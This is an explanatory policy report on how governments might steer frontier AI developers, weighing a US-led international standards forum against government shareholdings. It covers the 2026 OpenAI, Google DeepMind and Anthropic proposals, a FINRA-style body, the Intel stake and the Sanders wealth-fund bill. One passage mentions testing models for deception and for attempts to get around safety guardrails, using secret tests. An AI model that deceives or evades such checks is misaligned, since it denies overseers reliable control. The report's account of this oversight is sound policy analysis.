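# International governance forums for AI as an alternative to direct state investment

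## Two ways for governments to steer AI developers

In the first two days of July 2026, two OpenAI proposals for public influence over advanced artificial intelligence became public. On 1 July the *Financial Times* published an article by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling for a US-led international forum to set AI standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The next day, other outlets repeated a second *Financial Times* story, which said OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5% of its shares. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's latest valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026).

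The two proposals reflect two old ways for a state to steer a powerful industry: making rules, alone or with other states, and owning part of the business. A forum takes the first approach. It is a standing international body in which governments, often with companies and independent experts, agree on standards and assess risks, and it need not have legal power. An equity stake takes the second approach, giving the state part of a company's shares and whatever rights they carry. Both proposals target the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time.

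OpenAI was advancing both a forum and a government stake in the same week, which makes it hard to see them as rivals, even though a forum could offer public influence without public ownership. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) suggested that the two might fit together, since a forum could let the government invest while regulating more lightly. It also reported that the talks about a stake were very preliminary. Whether a forum can replace a stake still has to be tested by examining how each one works, and the answer may well differ from one public purpose to the next.

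### What a shareholder owns

A share is a bundle of rights. It gives its holder a claim on the company's profit, received as dividends when the board decides to pay them or as a gain when the holder sells shares that have risen in value. Shareholders can usually vote on who sits on the board of directors and on a few large matters such as a merger. A board seat gives more day-to-day influence than votes do, because the directors hire and fire the chief executive. Directors can also ask for information that ordinary shareholders won't find in the published accounts, such as the test results of an unreleased model. Some shareholders also hold a veto, if the company's founding documents or a contract grants one.

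Companies often separate ownership from control, so it is impossible to tell how much power a shareholder has from its percentage stake alone. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation holds 26% of the business but legally controls it, as The Next Web notes, and in July nobody had settled what votes a government's 5% stake would carry.

Marlow, a hypothetical company, trains frontier models and is worth $4 billion. It earns $200 million a year, pays $40 million of that in tax, and distributes $80 million as dividends. The government could hold a passive 5% stake, which means it has agreed not to use its shares to direct the company. It could instead hold 51%, or a single golden share, which lets its owner veto certain named decisions however little of the company it owns.

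| | 5% passive stake | 51% stake | Golden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly dividend | $4 million | $40.8 million | None |
| Value of the holding | $200 million | $2.04 billion | Close to nothing |
| Votes | 5%, with a promise not to steer | Enough to win any vote that needs a simple majority | None on ordinary business |
| Board | No seat | Can choose the directors | No seat, unless the terms grant one |
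| Information | What every shareholder gets | Board papers, through its directors | Whatever the terms specify |
| Veto | None | Can outvote the rest on most matters | On the named decisions only |

Suppose that Marlow's own testers have doubts about a new model and its managers want to release it anyway. The passive holder finds out when everyone else does, and has promised not to interfere. The 51% holder can vote in new directors, who can dismiss the managers, but calling a shareholders' meeting may take weeks, and the owners of the other 49% may go to court if they think the state is running Marlow at their expense. The holder of the golden share can stop the release immediately if the share's terms give it a veto over new models, but not if they cover only a sale to a foreign buyer. Because the golden share gives only a veto, its holder also cannot make Marlow take a new step, such as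 hiring more security staff.

All three holdings also apply only to Marlow. A competitor is free to release a model like the one Marlow held back. OpenAI suggested that other US developers cede similar stakes, and the press named Anthropic, Google and Meta, but The Next Web found it unclear whether any of them would agree. Even if they did, the arrangement would not cover developers in other countries.

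### Subsidies, loans, contracts and nationalisation

Governments can also put money into companies without owning a share of them, though people often confuse these methods with ownership. Suppose the government has $100 million for Marlow. If it gives a subsidy, it doesn't get the money back, but it can attach conditions to the grant, such as requiring Marlow to build its next data centre at home. If it makes a loan, Marlow repays the money with interest. The government can attach conditions until the loan is repaid, but it earns nothing extra if Marlow becomes ten times as valuable. If it signs a procurement contract, it gets a product, such as a year's use of Marlow's models in its offices. It can require security tests as a term of the purchase and buy from another company if Marlow refuses.

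If the government buys newly issued shares instead, $100 million gets it about 2.4% of Marlow. That stake has no end date, and its value rises and falls with the company's. Under full nationalisation, the state owns the whole company, so it takes all the profits and losses, and there are no outside shareholders to object.

OpenAI's offer differs from these because the company would receive no money for its shares. It would donate them to a public wealth fund, a state-run fund that holds assets and uses the returns for the public. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* identifies the model as the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays Alaska residents a yearly dividend out of oil wealth. Economically, this is closer to a tax paid in shares than to an investment. Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill that would impose an actual tax of this kind, a one-time 50% stock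 tax on large AI companies.

A small stake adds little income compared with tax. In the example, the treasury already collects $40 million a year in tax from Marlow, ten times the dividend on a 5% holding. Critics of the OpenAI offer made much the same point in July. The substitutes that Axios lists include a levy on companies' pre-tax income and a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. But shares, unlike a tax on profits, capture growth in a company's value before it has made any profit, which could be a large part of the money at stake for AI developers.

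### What a forum does

A forum usually addresses governments, which in turn make the companies within their borders comply. It can therefore influence far more companies than any shareholding could, but with much less control over them.

The practice of sorting international AI bodies by function dates to two papers from 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed eight functions. Four concern the technology itself: safety research, building expert consensus, developing frontier models, and giving people access to them. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as advanced chips. Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so AI developers contributed to this literature from the start. Two months later, *International AI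 Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models.

Five functions are enough to compare international forums with state ownership: expert assessment, standard-setting, verification, enforcement, and technology sharing. It helps to consider how each would apply to Marlow and its doubtful model.

Expert assessment would give governments a shared account of what models like Marlow's can do and how they might fail. The usual precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which surveys the science for governments without telling them what to do. Ho and colleagues doubted that a panel on AI could do the same soon. The climate panel's latest assessment at the time drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison. Even a good assessment would not require Marlow to act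 on it.

A standard is more definite, and might specify that a developer must test whether a model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and how to run the test. But international standard-setting is slow, and a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be both outdated and widely available. Broad membership slows the process further, so Ho and colleagues thought smaller groups of states might have to deal with urgent risks first.

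Commentators disagree about whether a standard has any force without a penalty behind it. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank, argues that voluntary compliance makes the result "only a suggestion, not a standard". That seems too strong, since Maas and Villalobos point out that soft law, meaning international rules that are not legally binding, can still spread and shape behaviour. Many states follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering, without being full members, because they think it is in their own interest. But the task force also has a blacklist, and countries on it have trouble in the financial markets. The example therefore shows that a standard can work without formal legal force, but not whether it can work without any pressure.

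Verification means that outsiders check whether a party is doing what it agreed to do. Ho and colleagues describe checks that vary in how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive, Marlow or its government reports on itself, as states do under the Paris Agreement on climate. In the next, a forum's reviewers examine whether Marlow's home country has adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. The international bodies for aviation and shipping work this way. In the most intrusive, inspectors would look for large data centres and go inside, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites. It is harder to get states to agree to more intrusive checks.

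If the checks reveal a breach, the forum's members usually have to enforce the rules, because a forum rarely has penalties of its own. Members can cut off computing resources or refuse to import AI from countries that break the rules. Maas and Villalobos review one design, by Robert Trager and others, that would certify whole countries. Trade barriers would apply to countries that fail certification and to those whose supply chains include AI from uncertified places. For Marlow, the penalty would be lost customers abroad.

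Sharing technology may be what gives countries a reason to follow a forum's rules, because the forum can offer access to countries that join and withhold it from countries that cheat. In Altman's version, participants would get the technology if they follow the rules. But general-purpose models can do harm as well as good, so a forum that shares them widely might spread the abilities it exists to contain. Ho and colleagues saw this problem in their own proposal for a body to distribute frontier AI and had no full answer to it.

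Maas and Villalobos later treated enforcement as a separate model and added one for stabilisation and emergency response, which none of the eight earlier functions covered. They also considered alternatives to creating a new institution, such as adapting existing bodies or having one country pass rules that have effects abroad, as US controls on chip exports do. They warned that states now prefer extending existing institutions to creating new ones.

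By 2026, more organizations were also involved in AI governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes company leaders taking part in talks with governments, a United Nations forum on AI that held its first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, and Chinese plans for a separate set of institutions. The 2023 papers were mostly about what kind of body the world needs, but who will control it is now also a question.

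### Six public aims

How good each instrument is depends on what the public wants from it. Six aims cover most of what people in this debate have asked for.

1. Safe conduct: developers test their models for dangerous abilities, hold back or repair the ones that fail, and protect them from theft.
2. Information: governments learn what the models can do and what has gone wrong with them, early enough to act. At present developers train frontier models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into, as SiliconANGLE points out.
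3. Restraint of racing: no developer skimps on safety for fear that a competitor will get there first. This takes commitments from several developers at once, and probably from several countries.
4. A share of profits: the public gets part of the money that AI makes. None of the eight functions in Ho and colleagues would collect or pay out any.
5. Access for other countries: people outside the few states that have frontier developers can use the technology on fair terms. A fund that pays dividends to Americans does nothing for them.
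6. Control in an emergency: somebody has the authority to stop a release, or withdraw a model already in use, within hours or days.

A government does not necessarily need shares or a forum for the last of these. In June 2026 a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, to pull two of its models for a time. The US government, which owned no part of OpenAI at the time, had also delayed the company's GPT-5.6 days before the news of the 5% offer.

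The aims can also conflict. A government that owns part of a developer makes money when the developer's models sell, but it may also have to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. Axios raised this concern about the OpenAI offer, saying that a stake would give the government a financial interest in whether to limit a release. Marlow's 51% owner could stop the doubtful model, but it would bear 51% of the cost.

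## The 2026 proposal for a US-led AI forum

Altman's article of 1 July was the third version of an idea that OpenAI had been putting to governments since the spring. Over seven weeks, the proposed membership changed from the whole world, including China, to the democracies, and then to anyone willing to follow the rules. The benefits offered to members also changed, but OpenAI wanted American leadership throughout. Altman had already called for this in July 2024, when he told Axios (2024) that he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition" so that a democratic vision of AI would win out over an authoritarian one.

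### Three versions in seven weeks

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the first version of the proposal to reporters in Washington on 13 May, hours before President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Beijing. According to Bloomberg's report of the briefing, carried by The Star as *OpenAI floats idea of global AI governance body with US, China* (2026), OpenAI would support a US-led global body with China as a member. Lehane said it could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which China also belongs. He said one way to start would be to connect the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, with the AI safety institutes that other governments were creating.

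The IAEA sends inspectors into other countries' facilities, whereas a forum built on a network of testing offices would more likely swap methods and results. Lehane also said OpenAI wanted the US to make government evaluation of the most advanced models compulsory, so that the tests could take place in a classified setting. CAISI could probably share little from those tests with a Chinese counterpart. Lehane said only that China might "potentially participate". White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

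The second version came out of the G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains on 17 June. Trump and the other leaders had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The press could not attend, but Axios' *New global order* confirmed some of what the executives said. Altman asked for an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing, provide impartial expert analysis of capabilities and risks, and give nations a place to cooperate. Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body that would work closely with "the international democratic community".

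China was no longer part of the proposal. Lehane told reporters afterwards that countries and companies were coalescing around a forum for "the different democratic countries", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He hoped its standards would help those countries keep their access to frontier models. Access mattered to the people at the meeting because Washington had issued its order against Anthropic only the week before. An OpenAI official added that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018.

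Much of this account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in reporting agreement. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* reports that the other companies did not immediately answer questions about the discussion. Trump called the meeting excellent and said that AI needed care, which falls well short of endorsing a forum. The word "democratic" was also used loosely. Egypt, whose government few people would call a democracy, took part as a guest alongside Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea, and Altman sat next to its president.

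Altman published the third version in the *Financial Times* two weeks later. He kept the standards and the expert analysis. At Évian he had spoken of a venue for cooperation, but the forum would now make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE reported that its members would include government representatives and independent technical experts. Altman cited aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models alongside the IAEA. He also proposed a stronger role for the forum than before, writing that it could be a "governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely.

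| | 13 May, Lehane in Washington | 17 June, Altman and Lehane at Évian | 1 July, Altman in the *Financial Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Countries around the world, potentially including China | Democratic countries | Nations and companies that take part and follow the rules |
| Functions and powers | Global safety standards; no penalty named | Testing standards, expert analysis, cooperation; no penalty named | Standards, expert analysis, and access to technology for those who comply |
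| Who sits on it | Perhaps CAISI and other countries' AI institutes | Governments, working with companies; no seats specified | Government representatives, independent experts and others |
| What members receive | Safer and more resilient systems | A better chance of continued access to frontier models | The technology |

Read literally, the July wording makes China eligible again, since it sets conditions on a country's conduct but not on how it chooses its government. But if China met those conditions, it would have a claim on American frontier models, and US developers were already complaining that Chinese companies used the outputs of those models to build cheap rivals. OpenAI soon moved away from the literal reading. On 15 July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) quoted Altman's sentence as part of a plan for a "US-led democratic AI stack",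 meaning a full set of AI technology from democratic countries. It did not mention China. The company seems to have left open whether China could join, perhaps because any firm answer would lose it either White House support or the claim that the forum is global.

The offer of technology gives the July version some force, but it influences the wrong parties if the aim is to govern developers. Kenya has no frontier developer, so it would benefit from access and be hurt by losing it. Marlow already has the technology, so it would have little reason to care if a forum refused to share other companies' models with it. Only losing customers abroad would hurt it, and that would require the members to agree to close their markets. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Altman's plan as using access to both markets and models for leverage, which might be enough to restrain a company like Marlow,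 but Altman's own sentence mentions only the technology.

The forum also could not promise that technology by itself. The companies own the models, and the June order had just shown that Washington could stop a company from supplying them abroad. Even a country that followed every rule would still depend on the companies and Washington for access.

Of the six public aims, Altman's forum most directly addresses information, restraint of racing and access for other countries. Its standards might also improve safe conduct. The forum would not collect profits for the public, and Altman did not propose giving anyone there the power to halt a release within hours.

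In his July post, Lehane also proposed building the international framework on state and federal law. California, New York and Illinois had passed similar laws on frontier safety, which he thought could add up to a national standard. Congress would then write a federal law with CAISI at the centre of testing, and the international framework would be based on that law. The forum would therefore inherit whatever powers CAISI had, and OpenAI wanted those to be limited. Its June blueprint said CAISI's role should be to evaluate the most capable models and recommend fixes, but "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted by thezvi in the newsletter post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

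### Hassabis's standards body and the FINRA model

Hassabis published a more detailed plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He suggested that the US could first set up a single national body, which other countries might later build on. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US stockbrokers.

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means it sets and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government regulator, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees federal markets regulation. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

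FINRA's power to punish its members comes from the law. Thomas (2026), a lawyer who had proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that membership in such bodies is compulsory and that their rules bind members with the force of law. FINRA enforces its rules directly and can fine, suspend or expel a broker. Since brokers generally need to belong in order to deal with the public, expulsion can put a firm out of business. A member that objects can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also remove FINRA's rules or add its own.

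Hassabis would apply this design to frontier models, defined as those that score above the standards body's thresholds on a set of benchmarks it would choose and regularly update. Developers would at first hand over these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safety guardrails. It would write its first tests in consultation with the developers and later build secret ones, so that nobody could tune a model to pass them.

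Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of entry to the US market, including for foreign and open models. In the voluntary stage, Marlow could submit its doubtful model, get a bad result on day 20 and still release the model on day 31, but in the compulsory stage it would lose all its American customers after the same result. Hassabis also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger were serious enough, which goes further towards restraining a race than Altman's published sentence does.

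In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and that the body should ideally be operating before the end of the year. Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's Satya Nadella and the heads of Block and Box as supporters of the plan, and Altman also praised it. It also had some backing in government. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, Bloomberg reported three days after the essay came out that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

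Thomas supported the idea but found enforcement the least developed part of the proposals, which did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules or contested a finding. In his design, the body's staff would audit developers' work from the selection of training data onwards, including work on models used only internally. The body could impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while its government supervisor would handle large fines and the suspension of released models. He would have an expanded CAISI supervise the body, because the SEC lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model helps with cyber or biological attacks.

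Thomas would also change the funding. Good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year, so the body needs the industry's money, but if it depended on fees from a handful of developers, it might hesitate to upset one of them. He would instead charge the companies that sell computing power and let them pass the cost on to all their customers. Most of this, including an antitrust exemption that would let competitors coordinate on safety, requires an act of Congress.

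The body would have less reach over foreign developers than Hassabis's essay suggests. A law could forbid American cloud companies to host an uncertified foreign model, which would cover most business use, but Thomas concedes that a determined individual would still get hold of it. He would make foreign developers obey the body's rules without giving them a vote or a board seat. That may be normal for a national regulator, but it is awkward for an international forum. According to Thomas, Google's policy paper envisages a reciprocal system in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts the other countries' approvals. A forum would be a natural place to agree on what those tests must contain.

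### From a supervised body to a private one

By September, AI developers were pursuing the idea without the government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing a joint standards body before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for coordination on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, and credited the idea to Hassabis. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, reportedly advised Trump against the plan, according to Gold (2026), *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

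In a policy statement that month, OpenAI promised to build a voluntary effort "with or without government support". It also said it would argue for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities, managing risk and deciding when development should slow or stop. Shah, reporting for Reuters, quotes the company as saying that the US needs credible standards at home to lead internationally. The call for compatible approaches is more modest than the July request, because countries can have compatible standards without a common forum.

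The most specific report of the new body appeared on 24 September. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays The Information's account that the three companies had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

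That removes most of what makes FINRA effective. A broker cannot leave FINRA and carry on as before, and a regulator or judge can rule against it in a dispute with FINRA. Marlow could decline to join a private authority, or resign when it disliked a ruling. The companies had not said what enforcement powers the authority would have. It might still be useful, since governments would learn from its common tests and incident reports if it shared them. But it could make a member hold back a model only if the members had signed contracts to that effect or feared the embarrassment of walking out.

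In early December, it was still unclear whether the authority would open on time. The White House met six companies on 3 December, including the three behind the plan, to follow up a separate voluntary accord from September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House statement. The quoted passages do not mention the Standards Authority. The three companies' launch window for the authority runs into 2027, so the plan may still be on schedule, though the accord may have superseded it. Either way, the companies seem likely to choose their auditors before the authority can certify any.

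### Objections to the companies' plans

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made the best-known case for accepting the Évian offer with changes in the Brookings commentary of 1 July. He thought the companies clearly wanted uniform rules, because different rules in every country would stop a developer from selling the same product everywhere and make the market less valuable to it. He took Amodei's plea to the G7 to "resist the temptation to splinter" as a request for uniform regulation. Axios understood the same words as a call for democracies to stick together against authoritarian governments, so they are weak evidence about Amodei's motives. The evidence about OpenAI's motives is better, because Lehane complained in his July post about a "patchwork" of state laws and argued for a single national standard.

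The proposal can still be a good one even if it is self-interested, and Wheeler did not ask the G7 to reject it. Uniform rules also benefit the public, since they make it harder for a developer to escape strict rules by moving somewhere lax. He worried that the companies would settle for technical standards and leave out their own behaviour. A technical standard might specify how Marlow's AI agents exchange messages with another company's agents, while a behavioural standard would require Marlow to let smaller companies connect to its models on fair terms and have auditors check that it does.

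Wheeler therefore set two conditions. Governments and civil society must write the standards together with the companies, and the standards must be enforceable. Altman's article, published the same day, partly meets the first condition. It proposes seats for governments and independent experts but does not name civil society, which would have to come under "others". It proposes to enforce the standards by withholding technology, but this does not address developers that already have it.

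Hassabis has a reasonable defence for making his scheme voluntary at first. Nobody yet knows which tests reliably find a dangerous model, and a government that made a bad test compulsory would block safe models and let unsafe ones through. But this defence depends on the scheme later becoming compulsory. In July he envisaged a supervised body that could become compulsory "quickly", but by late September the companies were planning one with no supervisor.

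Smaller developers object to who will take part. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs on 13 September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails and said that the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Gomez had attended the Évian lunch, which evidently did not reassure him. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, raised a related objection after Amodei renewed his call for regulation in November. In an Axios report reposted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits but the many businesses that customise small models cannot.

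Hassabis had tried to address this in advance by exempting every model below the frontier and giving open-source developers seats on the board. The exemption answers Sacks's point about cost fairly well. Thomas would set the threshold for now at 10^26 computing operations used in training. Only a handful of models on the market exceed that, and anyone who can afford that much computing can afford the paperwork. However, the exemption weakens safety, because people can download smaller models and remove their guardrails.

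The exemption helps Gomez much less. Established developers would gain from defining the frontier to suit themselves, so Thomas has the government supervisor decide where it begins. Even under his design, Cohere, as a foreign company, would have to obey the rules if its models crossed that line but would have no vote on them. An international forum could do better than a national body, but only if countries such as Canada had a real share in writing its standards. OpenAI has not said how a US-led forum would make decisions.

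Amodei disagrees with the other two about who should be able to block a model's release. He wants a federal agency closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, with the power to block releases from the agency's first day and no voluntary stage. Such an agency answers to elected politicians and does not depend on the goodwill of the companies it regulates. Thomas replies that Congress does not write laws that let civil servants earn $1 million, so the agency would struggle to hire people who understand the models. He adds that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and that a self-regulatory board would be harder for a president to influence. Both points seem fair, though a board that is harder for a president to influence would also be less accountable to voters.

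The companies moved closer to Amodei's view during the autumn. On 30 November he proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. He also suggested giving the government authority to block training as well as releases, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and for requiring developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Someone would have to judge that proof and be able to reject it, a power that OpenAI had declined to give CAISI in its June blueprint.

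## Government shareholding in Intel and the proposed 5% stake in AI developers

A shareholder with enough votes, or the right veto, could reject a developer's proof that its safeguards work, even if no regulator could. But when the US government bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it accepted almost no say in running the company. Trump points to that deal when he talks about owning part of OpenAI and Anthropic. Intel has published the terms of its deal, while OpenAI and the White House have not said what rights a 5% stake would give the government.

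### How the government came to own 9.9% of Intel

Intel stood to receive about $11 billion in grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the US. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that Intel had agreed to give the government a 10% stake. "I think you should pay us 10% of your company," he recalled saying, according to Fortune (2025).

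The government bought its Intel shares with money it had already promised the company as grants. Intel announced on 22 August that the government would buy 433.3 million new shares for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 each, which was below the market price. Of this, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants that the Commerce Department had awarded but not yet paid. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme for supplying secure chips to the Defense Department, and Intel still has to do that work.

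According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that listed US companies must file after major events, the government received 274.6 million shares when the deal closed on 27 August. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, to be released as Intel receives the Secure Enclave money. If some of that money never arrives, the government gets half of the shares still in escrow without paying for them, and the other half lapse.

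The government also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. They cover up to 240.5 million shares at $20 each and last five years, but the government can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which manufactures chips, falls below 51%. If that had happened by late October 2026, when Intel's share price was about $95, the government could have bought nearly $23 billion of stock for under $5 billion. Intel's other shareholders would bear that cost, so the warrants give the company a strong reason to keep its factories and come closer to steering Intel than any other part of the shareholding.

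The government has no board seat and no special right to information. It must vote as Intel's board recommends, except on actions that would break the agreement, make it hard for Intel to comply with it, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. For example, it could vote against a proposal to drop Intel's defence work. On ordinary business, its shares strengthen Intel's directors against the other shareholders, and Intel warned those shareholders that they would lose influence.

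The government also gave up conditions on Intel's conduct. According to a second filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 29 August, the amended grant agreement no longer requires Intel to meet project milestones to receive its money, share some of the cash from successful projects, or follow workforce policies beyond those required by law. Intel still may not use the awards for dividends or share buybacks, and it faces limits on expanding production in certain foreign countries and on research with certain foreign entities. If it breaks these rules, the Commerce Department may be able to demand the money back. These limits come from the CHIPS Act and the grant agreement, and would apply even if the government owned no shares.

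The government has used its influence to help Intel find customers, but it is not known to have used its shares to make Intel do anything. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick personally pushed deals for Intel with Nvidia, SpaceX and reportedly Apple, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Advisor Perspectives' *Apple is Giving Intel's Turnaround Some Momentum* (2026).

The stake has done very well as an investment. It was worth about $36 billion by April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). It later reached $61 billion before a sharp selloff cut it to roughly $41 billion by late October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Mint. The $20 billion drop was more than twice what the government had paid, but still left a gain of about $32 billion. To turn that gain into cash, the government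 has to sell shares, which the agreement has allowed since late August 2026, but only through offerings in which a group of banks places the shares with many investors.

### The other equity deals

By late October, the US government had announced 43 deals for shares or warrants in Trump's second term, the largest of them with Intel, according to the same article. The Council on Foreign Relations put total spending at around $30 billion. At least 16 of the deals involve metals, minerals and other natural resources, 14 involve semiconductors, and nine involve quantum computing, including a $1 billion commitment to IBM. Many also include loans or supply agreements. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, from 1 December, uses a count of companies rather than deals by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

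The rights attached to the holdings vary. The government has a golden share in U.S. Steel and agreed to take about 2% of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. Different departments made the deals. Commerce bought into Intel, Defense bought into the rare-earth producer MP Materials, and Energy took warrants in Lithium Americas. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told the *Journal* that there were "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". Nobody has the job of judging whether the government owns too much of one industry, when it should sell, or whether a holding still serves its original purpose.

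Analysts also told the *Journal* that many of the deals rest on untested legal authority. Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or a later administration could find its agreement "unauthorized, void or voidable". The Commerce Department had CHIPS Act money to exchange for Intel's shares, but it has no comparable grants to convert at OpenAI or Anthropic. Axios reports that a deal with the AI labs would probably need an act of Congress. Tad DeHaven of Cato told CBS News that the administration had built its portfolio without the congressional approval that the 2008 bank rescues had. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the stakes in 2027.

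### OpenAI's fund, the Sanders bill and Anthropic's alternative

Altman first pitched a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (2026). OpenAI published a version of the idea in a 13-page paper on 6 April 2026. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in growth from AI. Altman described the paper as a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Critics quoted by Goldman (2026) dismissed the paper's ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

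Under the offer reported in July, a single government vehicle would hold 5% of each leading US developer. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is much more detailed. Companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI would pay a tax in newly issued shares until the government held 50% of each company. Marlow would have to issue as many new shares as it already had, and its existing owners' holding would shrink from $4 billion to $2 billion. The government would receive half of every class of share, including the special class with extra votes that the founder holds at companies such as Meta.

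Besides frontier developers, the bill covers data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold that Thomas proposed for his standards body. A company with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote all the shares. The president would appoint its members, with the Senate's approval, from lists provided by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would appoint as many directors to each company's board as the shares entitled it to. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit, and nobody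 could sue them for doing so.

With exactly half the votes, the commission could block an ordinary shareholder resolution but not pass one alone. In practice it would usually win at a listed company, because some of the other shareholders never vote. Its directors could then try to stop the release of a model like Marlow's doubtful one. However, the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in a way that coordinates competition between companies. It might therefore be unable to make every developer slow down at once, even though it owned half of each. A court would have to decide whether a joint pause for safety counts as coordinating competition.

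Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The midterms ended that control from January 2027, but Trump could still veto the bill.

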